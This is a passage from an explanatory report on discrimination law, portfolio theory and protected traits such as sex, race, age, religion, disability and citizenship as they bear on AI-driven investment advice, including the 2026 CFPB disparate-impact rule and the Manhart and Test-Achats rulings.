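| US federal law | No discrimination statute applies | Lawful, since age is part of her profile | Section 1981 may apply if the firm acted on his ethnicity, but not if it acted on his religion |
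| California's Unruh Act | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful, since the act does not list age | Probably unlawful |
| EU directives | Probably unlawful | No directive covers age in services | May be unlawful as ethnic discrimination, but no directive covers religion in services |
| UK Equality Act | Probably unlawful | Lawful under the exception for age | Probably unlawful |

Suitability rules also require Ruth's recommendation to fit her circumstances. If a pension covers her expenses and she is investing for her grandchildren, a firm that recommends 50% in stocks only because she is 62 may break those rules even if it breaks no discrimination law.

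### The US rule on disparate impact

European and British law forbid some neutral practices that have unequal effects. US credit regulations did too from 1977 until 2026, through the effects test. Suppose a broker lends clients money to buy more investments, but only if their accounts hold at least $250,000. If 20% of its white clients and 8% of its Black clients qualified, the effects test might have required the broker to show that the minimum met a legitimate business need and that no less unequal rule would have met it equally well.

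The CFPB removed the test from Regulation B in a rule published on April 22, 2026 and effective from July 21. Under the new text, the broker's minimum is lawful under ECOA unless the broker adopted or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people by race or another protected trait. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes, which lenders had set up for groups with poor access to loans.

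The CFPB's main argument concerns ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB found no such language in ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits. It said the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had relied only on congressional committee reports and had not examined the text.

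The bureau also gave practical reasons. A lender that fears being sued over unequal results may start deciding by race to even them out, which the law is supposed to prevent and which may raise constitutional problems. Lenders may also avoid new methods whose effects they can't predict, and the bureau specifically mentioned the burden on developers and users of AI models.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics cited a 1976 Senate report's statement that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". They also noted that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending has no wording about effects either, yet the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. The bureau replied that the same section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional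 discrimination, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption.

The bureau's reading of the text is serious, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well accept it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The critics have a stronger case on the practical effects, especially for AI. Many of them argued that intent is often hard to prove, so disparate-impact claims are an important check on automated lending models. A model can learn from past data to reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods even if its builders didn't mean to exclude anyone. The bureau answered that neutral policies can still be illegal if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination. But its new text covers a proxy only if someone designed or applied it with discriminatory intent, so it doesn't address a model that learns to discriminate without anyone intending it. Ultimately, the bureau said that Congress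 had made this choice and the bureau had to follow it.

Neutral lending practices can still be challenged in other ways. Mondaq (2026) warns lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still allow such claims. Private plaintiffs can also ask a court to read ECOA more broadly than the bureau does, as an appeals court in California did in 1982.

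Enforcement is increasingly left to the states. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The following month, 14 state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, much as the CFPB had argued about the effects test (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

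Two lawsuits challenge the federal rule, which remains in force while they continue. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, DC, on May 27. One of them, SolasAI, sells software that tests algorithms for discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29.

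This affects an AI advisor that steers people towards loans or helps decide who may borrow to invest. It doesn't change the law on investment advice, because the effects test never applied to such advice.

### Laws about AI

Recent AI laws add little. The EU's AI Act imposes its most demanding requirements, such as risk management, checks on training data and human oversight, on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not investment advice. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these requirements, which would make little difference to an advisor that only recommends investments. An advisor that also assesses clients' creditworthiness probably does count as high-risk.

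Other parts of the act apply more widely. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The act also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. An AI advisor that pressed confused elderly clients to put their savings into high-commission products might well break that rule, but one that recommended slightly fewer stocks to women would not.

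US state laws on AI and automated decisions mostly concern decisions to grant or refuse something. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered decisions that significantly affect whether a person gets a financial or lending service, or its cost or terms. That could include refusing someone an advisory account, but a recommendation to hold 70% in stocks doesn't fit the wording well. The legislature has since narrowed the law and moved its start to January 2027. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also cover financial services, but define them as loans, payments, bank accounts and similar services, which leaves out investment advice.

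Utah's AI law requires only that people in licensed occupations tell clients when they use generative AI for certain sensitive interactions, including personalised financial advice. Laura would learn from this disclosure that she was talking to a machine, but she wouldn't learn that it gave men different answers.

Texas has banned the use of AI with intent to discriminate since January 2026, but under the law a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. The law exempts insurers already subject to insurance statutes on discrimination or unfair practices, and it treats federally insured banks as complying if they follow banking law. The ban applies only to discrimination that already violates state or federal law, so if Laura lived in Texas, it would give her no new claim over her lower equity share.

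## Risk tolerance, age and wealth as grounds for different advice

Securities rules require an advisor to consider a client's age, finances and risk tolerance, but they don't specify how much each should change the recommendation. Portfolio theory does, with a formula for the equity share that best serves a given client. If the formula gives the same share for two clients, the advisor needs some other reason to treat them differently.

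### Merton's formula

The economist Robert Merton published the best-known version in 1969. For a client who has savings but no future earnings:

equity share = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more stocks should earn each year than a safe investment. Variance measures how widely stock returns swing, and equals their volatility squared. Risk aversion measures how strongly the client dislikes uncertainty, so a client with high risk tolerance has low risk aversion. According to the investment manager Elm Wealth (2026), someone with a risk aversion of 2.5 wouldn't care whether she took or refused a coin toss that would raise her wealth by 40% or cut it by 20%. By the same calculation, someone with a risk aversion of 3 would need a gain of about 51% to accept the same possible loss.

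Suppose stocks are expected to earn 4% a year more than a safe investment, their volatility is 18%, and the client's risk aversion is 3. The variance is 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324, and the equity share is 0.04 / (3 × 0.0324), or about 41%.

The formula weighs expected return against a penalty for risk. Each extra percentage point in stocks adds the same amount of expected return, but the penalty grows with the square of the equity share. The first few points therefore add almost no penalty, and each later point adds more. For this client, the added penalty equals the added return at an equity share of 41%. A client with a risk aversion of 5 reaches that balance at 25%, and one with a risk aversion of 2 at 62%.

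For most working people, future pay is also a large asset, though it appears on no account statement. Choi, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Practical Finance*, explain how to include it. If a client's pay doesn't rise and fall with the stock market, it works much like a bond she already owns. She should then hold 41% of her total wealth, meaning savings plus future pay, in stocks. Because she can buy stocks only with her savings, the advisor multiplies 41% by 1 + (future earnings / savings) to find the share of her savings to hold in stocks. If she has $200,000 in savings and her future earnings are worth $200,000 today, that share doubles to 82%. The advisor caps the result at 100%, assuming she won't borrow to invest.

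Valuing future income is the hard part. Choi and colleagues solved a detailed life cycle model for 5,103 combinations of assumptions, then looked for the discount rates that made the simple formula match the model's answers. In their worked example, a 55-year-old earns $100,000 a year through age 66 and then receives $40,000 a year in retirement benefits. They discount this income by about 10% for each year until she retires and by less than 4% a year after that, which makes it worth $924,805 today. She has $1,000,000 in savings, so the multiplier is 1.92. Because they assume a risk aversion of 7 and a smaller reward for holding stocks, her stock share is 15.5% before applying the multiplier and 30% after, compared with 33% in the full model.

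The calculation uses the client's risk aversion, her savings, her expected pay and pension, how uncertain her pay is, and whether it moves with the market. A stockbroker earns less when stocks fall, so she should hold fewer of them than a university professor with the same salary and savings. If a 10% fall in the market permanently lowers a client's pay by 2%, the adjustment that Choi and colleagues propose would cut the 82% in the example above to 62%. According to *Two Stochastic Control Problems In Capital Structure and Portfolio Choice* (2021), the best share can even be zero if the long-run link between pay and the market is strong enough. For the average US household, the link is close to zero.

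The formula does not include sex or race because, although both are correlated with pay, savings and pensions, they add nothing once an advisor knows those facts about a client. Daniel and Laura have identical inputs, so they get the same answer. Because each has only $60,000 saved and 27 years of salary ahead, that answer is 100% in stocks, and it would be the same if their risk aversion were 10. An advisor might reasonably recommend less, since they have said only that they could sit through a loss of a third, and an account held entirely in stocks can lose half its value. But that reason applies equally to both. The advisor's forecast of stock returns may also be badly wrong, but the error would affect the advice to both clients equally.

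A fact may be relevant to the advice even if the formula leaves it out. The formula assumes, among other things, that a client has no essential spending to protect and no objection to any of the investments. A client whose faith forbids her to earn interest can't hold ordinary bonds, however well they suit her finances.

### What age stands for

Merton's original formula includes neither age nor time horizon. Munk notes in *A mean variance benchmark* that if investment opportunities stay the same over time, the best portfolio for a lifetime is also the best for a single period. The case for holding fewer stocks with age depends mainly on future earnings. *Target-Date Funds* (2025), a research review, explains that a young worker's future pay resembles a large holding of bonds, which she can balance with stocks. As she ages, she has fewer years of pay left, so she gradually replaces the stocks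 with bonds.

Age is therefore a rough guide to how much a client will still earn and when she will start spending her savings, and for many clients it is a poor one. A 35-year-old might have $60,000 for a house deposit due in three years and $40,000 in a retirement account. She needs the whole deposit on a fixed date and can't make do with less if stocks fall, so that money belongs in cash or short-term bonds. She has three decades of pay ahead to support her retirement account, and the formula would put all of it in stocks. A popular rule of thumb, which sets the equity share at 100 minus the client's age, would instead put 65% of each sum in stocks.

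A 62-year-old with $600,000 in savings and a $70,000 salary plans to work for ten more years. Discounted at 10% a year, her future pay is worth about $430,000. With a risk aversion of 3, her equity share is 71%. If she retired tomorrow, it would be 41%. Counting her pension would raise both figures. Under the rule of thumb, her share is 38% whether she retires or keeps working.

Choi and colleagues estimate that following this rule for life reduces the average investor's welfare as much as a 2% cut in lifetime consumption would, compared with 0.06% for their own formula. Everyone in their simulations works until the end of age 66, so the estimate leaves out the people for whom age is the least reliable guide, such as those who retire at 50 or 72. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, concludes that advisors should rely less on age and more on everything the client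 owns, owes and expects to earn.

Age matters in its own right when the law attaches consequences to it. In the United States, savers usually pay a 10% penalty on money they take out of a retirement account before age 59½. They can claim Social Security, the public pension, from 62, but those born in 1960 or later don't get the full amount unless they wait until 67. Two clients who retire next month at 57 and 61 therefore need different plans for the first few years, even if their finances are identical.

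Age also helps predict how long a client will live, which affects how fast she can spend her savings more than how she should invest them. In the model from *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization* (2026), where age matters mainly through mortality, the best equity share barely changes as people get older. Life expectancy matters more to how a client should invest if she has a pension, because a younger retiree has more payments to come. For retirees whose savings are ten times their annual pension, Choi and colleagues calculate an equity share of 44% at age 75 and 17% at 99. An advisor can estimate lifespan better by asking about health than by relying on age alone. Sex also predicts lifespan, but whether an advisor may use it is a separate question.

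Older people might also want less risk. In *Aging and financial risk-taking*, Ordali and Rapallini (2026) combined many earlier studies and found that risk aversion rises with age in surveys and in lottery experiments. But differences in health and cognitive ability explained much of the variation among the survey results, so a healthy 75-year-old may be no more cautious than she was at 50.

An advisor that can hold a conversation should therefore ask when the client will need each sum of money, how long she expects to work, and what income she will have afterwards. It still needs her date of birth to apply pension and tax rules, but for other purposes it should use her age only if she can't or won't answer these questions.

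### How advisors measure risk tolerance

A client's records show savings and pay but not risk aversion. *A Domain Specific Measure of Investment Risk Preference* (Kwak and Grable, 2025) describes two ways to estimate it. One is to have people choose between gambles, such as a certain $500 or a 50% chance of $1,000. The two are worth the same on average, so anyone who takes the $500 is at least somewhat risk-averse, and a series of such choices gives a numerical estimate of how risk-averse they are. But many people struggle with the probabilities, and their choices change from one test to the next. The correlation between people's results on two occasions can be as low as 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

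The other way is to ask people to describe themselves. A question in the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances offers four answers, including taking average financial risks in the hope of average returns. The Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, objects that the question doesn't define "average". One person may picture losing half of $5,000, and another losing a tenth of $300.

Advisors usually combine the answers to several questions into a risk tolerance score. Wahl and Kirchler (2020) report in *Risk Screening on the Financial Market* that many of the short questionnaires in use fall below the minimum standards of psychological testing. Dynamic Planner's *15 Question Attitude to Risk Questionnaire Due Diligence* (2024) describes how the company revised the questionnaire it supplies to advisors. Among other changes, the company set out to cut questions that clients see as tests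 of financial knowledge and questions that ask them to compare themselves with their peers. Both kinds could understate women's risk tolerance, because women on average are less confident about finance.

In most surveys, women report less risk tolerance than men. Rollins-Koons, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Gender, Marital Status, and Financial Confidence*, studied 4,199 US households that had rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. Among people of similar age, income, wealth and education, married women's ratings were on average 0.73 points lower than married men's, and single women's were 0.92 points lower than single men's. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviation of 2.74 points. All the factors in the analysis, including sex, marital status, age, race, wealth and financial confidence, together explained only about 24% of the variation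 in ratings, so an advisor who knew all of them would still have to ask clients about their risk tolerance.

Researchers disagree about whether sex itself affects risk tolerance. *Gender differences in financial risk tolerance* (2017) used the same Federal Reserve survey and attributed the gap to differences in men's and women's circumstances. Its analysis allowed the effect of each circumstance to vary by sex, which may be why it reached another conclusion.

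In experiments, the gap between men's and women's risk tolerance depends heavily on the method. Filippin (2022), in *Gender differences in risk attitudes*, puts it at zero in one common test, 0.17 standard deviations in another and 0.55 in two more. For comparison, men's and women's heights differ by about 2.6 standard deviations (Nelson, 2021). *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* pooled 54 studies that used the same lottery test on about 7,000 people. Fewer than 10% of the studies found a sex difference, and the pooled difference was negligible.

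A guaranteed option may be part of the explanation. In *Safe options and gender differences in risk attitudes*, Crosetto and Filippin (2023) gave 1,085 people one of three tests, each of which had a version with a guaranteed option and a version without. In one test, people chose ten times between a less risky gamble and a riskier one, and men and women made similar choices. When the researchers replaced the less risky gamble with a guaranteed sum, men took more risk than women. The guaranteed option had a significant effect in two of the three tests, but not when the researchers combined all three, so the evidence is only suggestive.

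If the effect is real, it matters for how advisors word their questions. Kwak and Grable's own questionnaire starts with a choice between a guaranteed bank product and a guaranteed government bond whose value may fluctuate slightly. Anyone who prefers the bank product gets the lowest score and sees no further questions. The average score in two surveys was below 2 on a 1-to-7 scale, so most people stopped at the first or second question. A questionnaire that compared two mixes of stocks and bonds might produce a smaller difference between men and women.

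A fair questionnaire should give the same average score to men and women who have the same risk tolerance, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. In *Is the DOSPERT gender invariant?*, Zhang, Foster and McKenna (2019) tested a popular scale of risk-taking in several areas of life and found that the relationships among the answers differed between men and women. A gap in scores may therefore reflect how people respond to the questions rather than how much risk they would take. *Measurement invariance of the Domain‐Specific Risk‐Taking (DOSPERT) scale* reports similar failures of invariance across sex, race and socioeconomic status, though with only about 50 people in each group. Neither study tested a questionnaire designed for financial advice. An advisory firm could test its own against what clients did in the last crash. If women who scored 40 sold less often than men who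 scored 40, the questionnaire underrates women's tolerance.

Race is an even worse guide to risk tolerance than sex. The Roosevelt Institute found that net worth, income and education explained about 10% of the variation in people's stated willingness to take risks, and race about 1%. It also cites several studies that found no difference between Black and white respondents after accounting for wealth or income. Rollins-Koons and colleagues found that Black respondents were 0.45 points more willing to take risks than white respondents in similar circumstances. An advisor that assumed its Black clients were cautious would be relying on a stereotype that isn't accurate even on average.

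### When caution comes from low confidence

Laura told her advisor that she was as comfortable with risk as Daniel. Suppose another client, Grace, asks for only 20% in stocks, saying that she is no good with money and that her parents always called the stock market a casino. A man with the same finances asks for 60%. The advisor has to decide whether to take Grace's answer at face value.

Answers like hers are probably common. In *Fearless Woman*, Bucher-Koenen, Alessie and colleagues (2025) asked 1,532 Dutch adults three basic questions about interest, inflation and diversification. About six weeks later, they asked the same questions without the "do not know" option, and the gap between men's and women's scores shrank substantially. The researchers estimate that women's lower confidence accounts for about 30% of the gap in measured financial literacy and their lower knowledge for the other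 70%. They also find that both confidence and knowledge are linked to owning stocks. Low confidence can also affect what people type to a chatbot. Choukhmane and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the gap between the equity shares GPT-5.2 recommended to men and to women came from differences in what the men and women had written.

There are good reasons to do as Grace asks. It is her money, and she would bear the losses. If the advisor talks her into 60% and she sells everything in the first crash, she may end up with less than if she had held 20% throughout. The preference is still hers even if her upbringing shaped it. Upbringing shapes other people's attitudes to risk too, and the man who wants 60% may have a father who boasted about his stocks. An advisor that discounted caution only in women, on the theory that society had taught them to be timid, would give a woman's word less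 weight than a man's. That is disparate treatment, even if the motive is to help her. Rollins-Koons and colleagues also advise against trying too hard to raise women's or anyone else's risk tolerance, partly because taking more risk doesn't reliably lead to better results.

But a preference that depends on a mistake may not be what the client really wants. Grace may think that cash is safe for 30 years. If it earns 1% a year and inflation is 3%, $10,000 will by then buy only what about $5,500 buys today. Philosophers also discuss adaptive preferences, in which people learn to want less because they never had the chance of more. If earlier generations of women had little say over investments and taught their daughters to avoid them, an advisor that never questions this reluctance to invest helps to pass it on.

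An advisor can question Grace's reasons without overriding her decision, so the two sides conflict less than they seem to. Suppose she saves $6,000 a year for 30 years, and stocks return 5% after inflation and bonds 2%. With 60% in stocks she would have about $325,000 in today's money, and with 20% about $268,000. To reach $325,000 with the cautious portfolio, she would have to save about $1,300 more each year. The advisor can show her these figures, explain how much each portfolio might lose in a crash, and ask again how much she wants in stocks. If she still wants 20%, it should recommend 20% and help her plan around it. Asking a third or fourth time would pressure her without telling the advisor anything new.

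The advisor should question clients who report a high willingness to take risks in the same way. About 15% of the people in the survey that Rollins-Koons and colleagues used were overconfident, meaning they rated their financial knowledge highly but did poorly on a short quiz. Overconfident married men rated their willingness to take risks 0.79 points higher than married men who knew little and realised it. An advisor that questioned only cautious clients would question mostly women, and would leave many men in portfolios they had chosen out of ignorance.

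Risk capacity also limits how far the advisor should defer to a client's risk tolerance. If a retiree who pays her rent out of her savings asks for 100% in stocks, the advisor shouldn't recommend it, even if she really does enjoy risk.

### Wealth

In the formula, greater savings lower the recommended share of stocks if future pay stays the same, although people often assume that richer clients should hold more because they can afford to lose more. Investment Officer's *Investors underestimate risk capacity, Yale finds* gives the example of a couple for whom a standard age-based rule would recommend 50% in stocks. The method of Choi and colleagues recommends well over 76%, but only 53% if the couple has $800,000 invested, because a crash would then cost them a larger part of their total wealth, including future pay.

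Risk capacity complicates this, because some spending can't shrink. An advisor can account for this by subtracting the cost of essentials from a client's total wealth before working out how much to put in stocks. Suppose a client has $100,000 in savings and future earnings worth another $100,000. With a risk aversion of 3, she would put 41% of her total wealth in stocks, which is $82,000, or 82% of her savings. But if she has promised to support her disabled brother, which will cost $120,000 in today's money, she can put only $80,000 of her wealth at risk. Forty-one percent of that is about $33,000, so her equity share falls to 33% of her savings. A client whose entire savings are $3,000 should usually keep the money in cash for emergencies, even though she has decades of pay ahead of her.

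These uses of wealth serve the client, but advisory firms also sort clients by wealth for their own reasons. Suppose a human planner costs a firm $1,000 per client each year, and the firm charges 1% of the client's assets. It breaks even on clients with $100,000 and loses money on those with less. The firm may fairly set a minimum, but a planner would be no less useful to someone with $20,000. The firm's AI advisor should tell her that the service requires $100,000, not that she doesn't need it. Serving one more client with software costs the firm little, so it has much less excuse for giving poorer clients a worse model.

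Fees can distort advice. Robo-advisors typically charge a percentage of assets, which avoids the commissions that tempt human advisors to push particular products. But Feng and colleagues point out that many robo-advisors favour funds run by their own parent companies, and that their sign-up process can steer clients towards premium services. A percentage fee also rewards the firm for keeping money invested. If a client inherits $50,000 and owes $50,000 at 8% interest, paying off the debt gives her a certain return of 8%, but a firm that charges 1% would forgo $500 a year in fees.

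Regulators set eligibility rules to protect investors. US securities rules have long reserved most private investments for people with more than $1 million apart from their home or an income above $200,000, on the theory that they can bear the losses. Wealth is a crude measure of that ability. A widow who lives off $1.1 million qualifies, while a young doctor earning $190,000 may not. An AI advisor has to respect the threshold, but meeting it doesn't make a product suitable for the client.

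### Unequal averages

Even if an advisor uses wealth only to serve its clients, its average advice will probably differ by race, because wealth does. Suppose it tells clients without three months of expenses in cash to save that much before buying stocks, and tells everyone else to put 80% in stocks. Any two clients in the same position get the same advice. But if 30% of its white clients and 50% of its Black clients lack that much cash, the average recommended share in stocks is 56% for white clients and 40% for Black clients.

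Some researchers see such gaps as a problem that financial education could help fix. Stocks have historically earned more than cash, so if Black families hold fewer of them, the wealth gap will tend to widen. The Roosevelt Institute rejects attempts to "correct" Black and Latinx Americans' attitudes to risk. It argues that avoiding losses is rational for people with low wages and little wealth, who are also more likely to support relatives and friends. In its view, the remedy is to address discrimination and unequal incomes, which individuals cannot do through their investment choices.

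The Roosevelt Institute has the better argument about individual advice. An advisor could close the 16-point gap by telling Black clients without a reserve to buy stocks anyway, but some of them would then have to sell at a loss to pay for a car repair. The advisor would also be treating clients differently because of race. Still, the gap gives the firm a reason to re-examine its rule. If a two-month reserve protects clients nearly as well as a three-month one, the lower requirement would let more people of every race start investing sooner. The firm could also do more to help clients save. According to Investment Officer, Choi himself thinks how much people save generally matters more than how they divide their savings between stocks and bonds.

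Equal averages wouldn't prove the advice was fair, either. Among clients who do have a reserve, those with less saved relative to their pay should hold a larger share in stocks, which could raise the average share for Black clients. An advisor that wrongly gave Black clients a smaller share in stocks than their finances justified might then produce the same average for both groups. To detect this, the firm would have to compare clients with the same savings, earnings, commitments and risk tolerance.

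## When a protected trait itself bears on the advice

Once an advisor knows a client's savings, earnings, commitments and risk tolerance, the client's sex and race add nothing to Merton's formula. Other protected traits can still matter. Two clients with the same finances may need different plans because one of them is Muslim, lives on disability benefits, is married or holds a US passport. Benchmarks of difference awareness test whether language models can recognise such cases.

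### Religion

Suppose a Muslim client asks for sharia-compliant funds. Managers of these funds avoid interest, alcohol and gambling, and also exclude companies whose interest-bearing debt exceeds a set limit, often around a third of their market value. If an included company still earns a little interest, investors usually give the corresponding share of their dividends to charity.

Besides changing the choice of stock fund, her request rules out the ordinary bonds in a standard portfolio and in most target-date funds. She could replace them with sukuk, certificates that pay investors a share of the rent or profit from an asset. Because most Islamic scholars forbid paying interest as well as earning it, she may also want to pay off a loan at 3% before investing at an expected 5%, which would look like a mistake in most other plans. The advisor should tell her about any higher fees and explain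 that funds without banks tend to depend more on technology companies. It should also ask which rules she follows, since Muslims disagree about some of them.

### Disability

The United States has two main disability benefits, with opposite implications for saving. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) goes to people with low incomes and few assets. Justice in Aging's *The SSI Resource Limit and Common Solutions* puts the asset limit at $2,000 for an individual and $3,000 for a married couple. Retirement savings can count towards it. In an example from AARP's *What financial resources count for SSI eligibility?*, someone with $1,600 in the bank and $2,000 in a mutual fund or retirement account is not eligible.

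Suppose a woman on SSI inherits $15,000 and asks where to keep it. An advisor would tell most people to put it in a savings account for emergencies. If she does that, she could lose up to $994 a month in SSI and, in many states, her Medicaid coverage.

A better choice may be an ABLE account, a tax-free savings account for disabled people. According to the Social Security Administration's *Spotlight on Achieving a Better Life Experience (ABLE) Accounts* (2026), SSI doesn't count the first $100,000 in the account, and people can pay in up to $20,000 in 2026, so the whole inheritance fits. She might still lose a month's benefit, because an inheritance counts as income under SSI in the month it arrives. After her death, the state may also claim money from the account to recover what Medicaid spent on her. The account is open only to people whose disability began before age 46, up from 26 before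 January 2026.

The other benefit, Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), goes to disabled people who have worked and paid Social Security taxes for long enough. Savings do not affect it, as the University of Kentucky Human Development Institute's *Comparing Supplemental Security Income (SSI) and Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI)* (2025) explains. If Laura's illness stops her working at 43, her years on a good salary should qualify her for SSDI. An advisor that knew only that she was disabled might tell her to keep her savings under $2,000, and she would needlessly run down a $60,000 account. The advisor therefore has to ask which benefit she receives or expects.

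### Marriage and citizenship

Marriage changes what people owe in tax. If one partner in a childless American couple earns $150,000 and the other earns nothing, they owe about $24,700 in federal income tax for 2026 if they are unmarried, and about $15,300 if they are married and file jointly. Marriage also lets the partner with no income put up to $7,500 into their own retirement account, because the earner's pay counts toward eligibility.

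The effect can be larger at death. In the United Kingdom, inheritance tax takes 40% of most estates above £325,000, but what a person leaves to a spouse or civil partner is usually exempt. If a man leaves £600,000 to his wife, his estate owes no tax, but if he leaves it to his girlfriend of thirty years, it owes £110,000. If he dies without a will in England, the girlfriend inherits nothing automatically. An advisor that gave both couples the same plan would fail the unmarried one. Marriage can also cost people money. AARP notes that SSI may count a spouse's assets, so a disabled client could lose her benefit by marrying someone with savings.

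Citizenship matters mainly because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Suppose an American in London buys a British index fund through an ISA, an account whose gains the UK doesn't tax. US law treats most foreign funds as passive foreign investment companies. Unless she has chosen one of the alternative methods, the US tax authority spreads her gain over the years she held the fund, taxes the portions assigned to earlier years at the top rate and adds interest. The fund may therefore be a bad choice for her even if it is ideal for her British neighbour. Some people subject to this rule don't think of themselves as American, such as those born in the United States who left as babies. An advisor can't identify them by accent or surname, so it should ask all its clients about citizenship.

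### Sex and length of life

Unlike these traits, sex bears on retirement planning mostly through a difference in average lifespan. At 2024 death rates, a 65-year-old woman can expect to live another 20.8 years and a man another 18.4 (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026, *United States Life Tables, 2024*). By the same tables, about 36% of women and 25% of men aged 65 would reach 90.

An advisor might therefore plan for a man's savings to last 25 years and a woman's to last 28. If each retires at 65 with $500,000 that earns 2% a year after inflation, the man can spend about $25,600 a year until he is 90. The woman can spend about $23,500 a year until she is 93, which is about $2,100 a year less because of her sex.

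There is a serious argument for using a client's sex to estimate how long their savings must last. If the advisor planned for everyone's savings to last until 90, more women than men would run out of money. But the average is a poor guide to any one client. At 2024 death rates, a randomly chosen 65-year-old man would outlive a randomly chosen 65-year-old woman about 42% of the time. The average also partly reflects habits such as smoking, which an advisor can ask about directly. Arias and colleagues report that the gap in life expectancy at birth grew from 2.0 years in 1900 to 7.8 in 1975, largely because men took up smoking earlier and in greater numbers, and had shrunk to 4.9 by 2024.

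It can also plan for everyone to live to the same late age. The table shows what $500,000 would pay under three such plans and how many people would outlive each.

| Savings last until age | Spending per year | Women who live longer | Men who live longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $25,600 | 36% | 25% |
| 95 | $22,300 | 15% | 9% |
| 100 | $20,000 | 3% | 1% |

Planning to age 95 rather than 90 makes both women and men much less likely to run out of money, and it cuts the difference between their risks from 11 percentage points to 6. It also means spending about $3,300 less a year. A man who follows this plan and is still alive at 90 will have about $105,000 left. If he dies at 80, he will have lived more frugally than he needed to, although his heirs will get what is left.

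A shared planning age doesn't affect all groups equally. At 65, Black men can expect to live another 16.5 years and Asian women another 24.8, so Black men will on average leave more of their savings unspent. An advisor can reduce this problem by using what clients say about their health. A woman with advanced heart disease can reasonably plan to spend faster than a healthy man whose parents both lived to 97, whereas a plan based on sex would have her spend more slowly. Knowing a client's sex would probably still improve the forecast a little after the advisor had asked about health, much as it did after Laura answered questions about risk. But even with health information, an advisor can't predict the year a client will die, so the remaining uncertainty is far larger than the difference in life expectancy between the sexes.

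Clients can also protect themselves without a forecast, by delaying Social Security to get a larger payment for life or by buying an annuity. The advisor can recalculate every few years, so that a client in good health at 80 gets a new plan.

### Two rulings on pensions and insurance

Courts have considered whether companies may charge women more because women live longer. In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court examined a pension fund with about 10,000 male and 2,000 female members. The department had found that its female employees would live a few years longer on average, so it made them contribute 14.84% more than comparable men, which lowered their take-home pay.

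The Court ruled that this violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex. It accepted that women live longer on average, but held that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for treating an individual worse. Many of the women would die sooner than the average man, and they would have taken home less pay throughout their careers with nothing to make up for it.

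The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court answered that all group insurance involves such subsidies, as when unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. It added that statisticians could surely find differences in lifespan by race too, and that Congress had ruled out such classifications. In the 2024 tables, Asian Americans aged 65 can expect to live 5.4 years longer than Black Americans of the same age, more than twice the gap between women and men.

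Chief Justice Burger makes the best objection in his dissent. An employer who assumes that women are too weak for a job can test each woman's strength, but no test shows when she will die. Burger argued that when facts about an individual can't be obtained, nothing should stop a pension plan from using reliable statistics.

The ruling was also narrow, because it let employers pay equal sums into each worker's account and leave her to buy the best annuity available, even though insurers might price it by sex. In 1983 the Court extended the rule to the benefits employers' plans pay, as Schanze notes in *Injustice by Generalization*. But in most of the United States, insurers may still pay a woman less each month than a man if she buys an annuity on her own. Her advisor therefore needs to know her sex to tell her that an annuity from her employer's plan might pay more.

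The European case, *Test-Achats*, concerned insurance that people buy for themselves. The 2004 directive on sex discrimination in services banned different premiums and benefits for men and women, but let member states keep them where reliable statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Council of the EU argued that men and women with different risks were not in comparable situations. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that comparability depends on a law's purpose. Because this directive's purpose was equal premiums, it had to treat men and women as comparable, and an exemption with no end date undermined that purpose. The exemption lapsed on December 21, 2012.

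This reasoning does little to explain why pricing by sex is wrong. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Kokott (2010), had explained it more fully in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*. She argued that lifespan depends heavily on work, diet, smoking and social conditions, and that insurers were using sex as a "substitute criterion" because it was easier to record. In her view, that convenience did not justify pricing by sex, just as it would not justify basing health insurance premiums on skin colour because skin cancer rates differ.

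In Insurance Europe's *Reaction to European gender ruling*, insurers objected that the ruling undermined pricing by risk. Schanze, another critic, cites a German newspaper report that the sex that had paid more gained little, while some premiums for the other sex rose sharply. The report appeared only weeks after the change, so it shows little about the long-term effect.

### Pricing by sex and planning by sex

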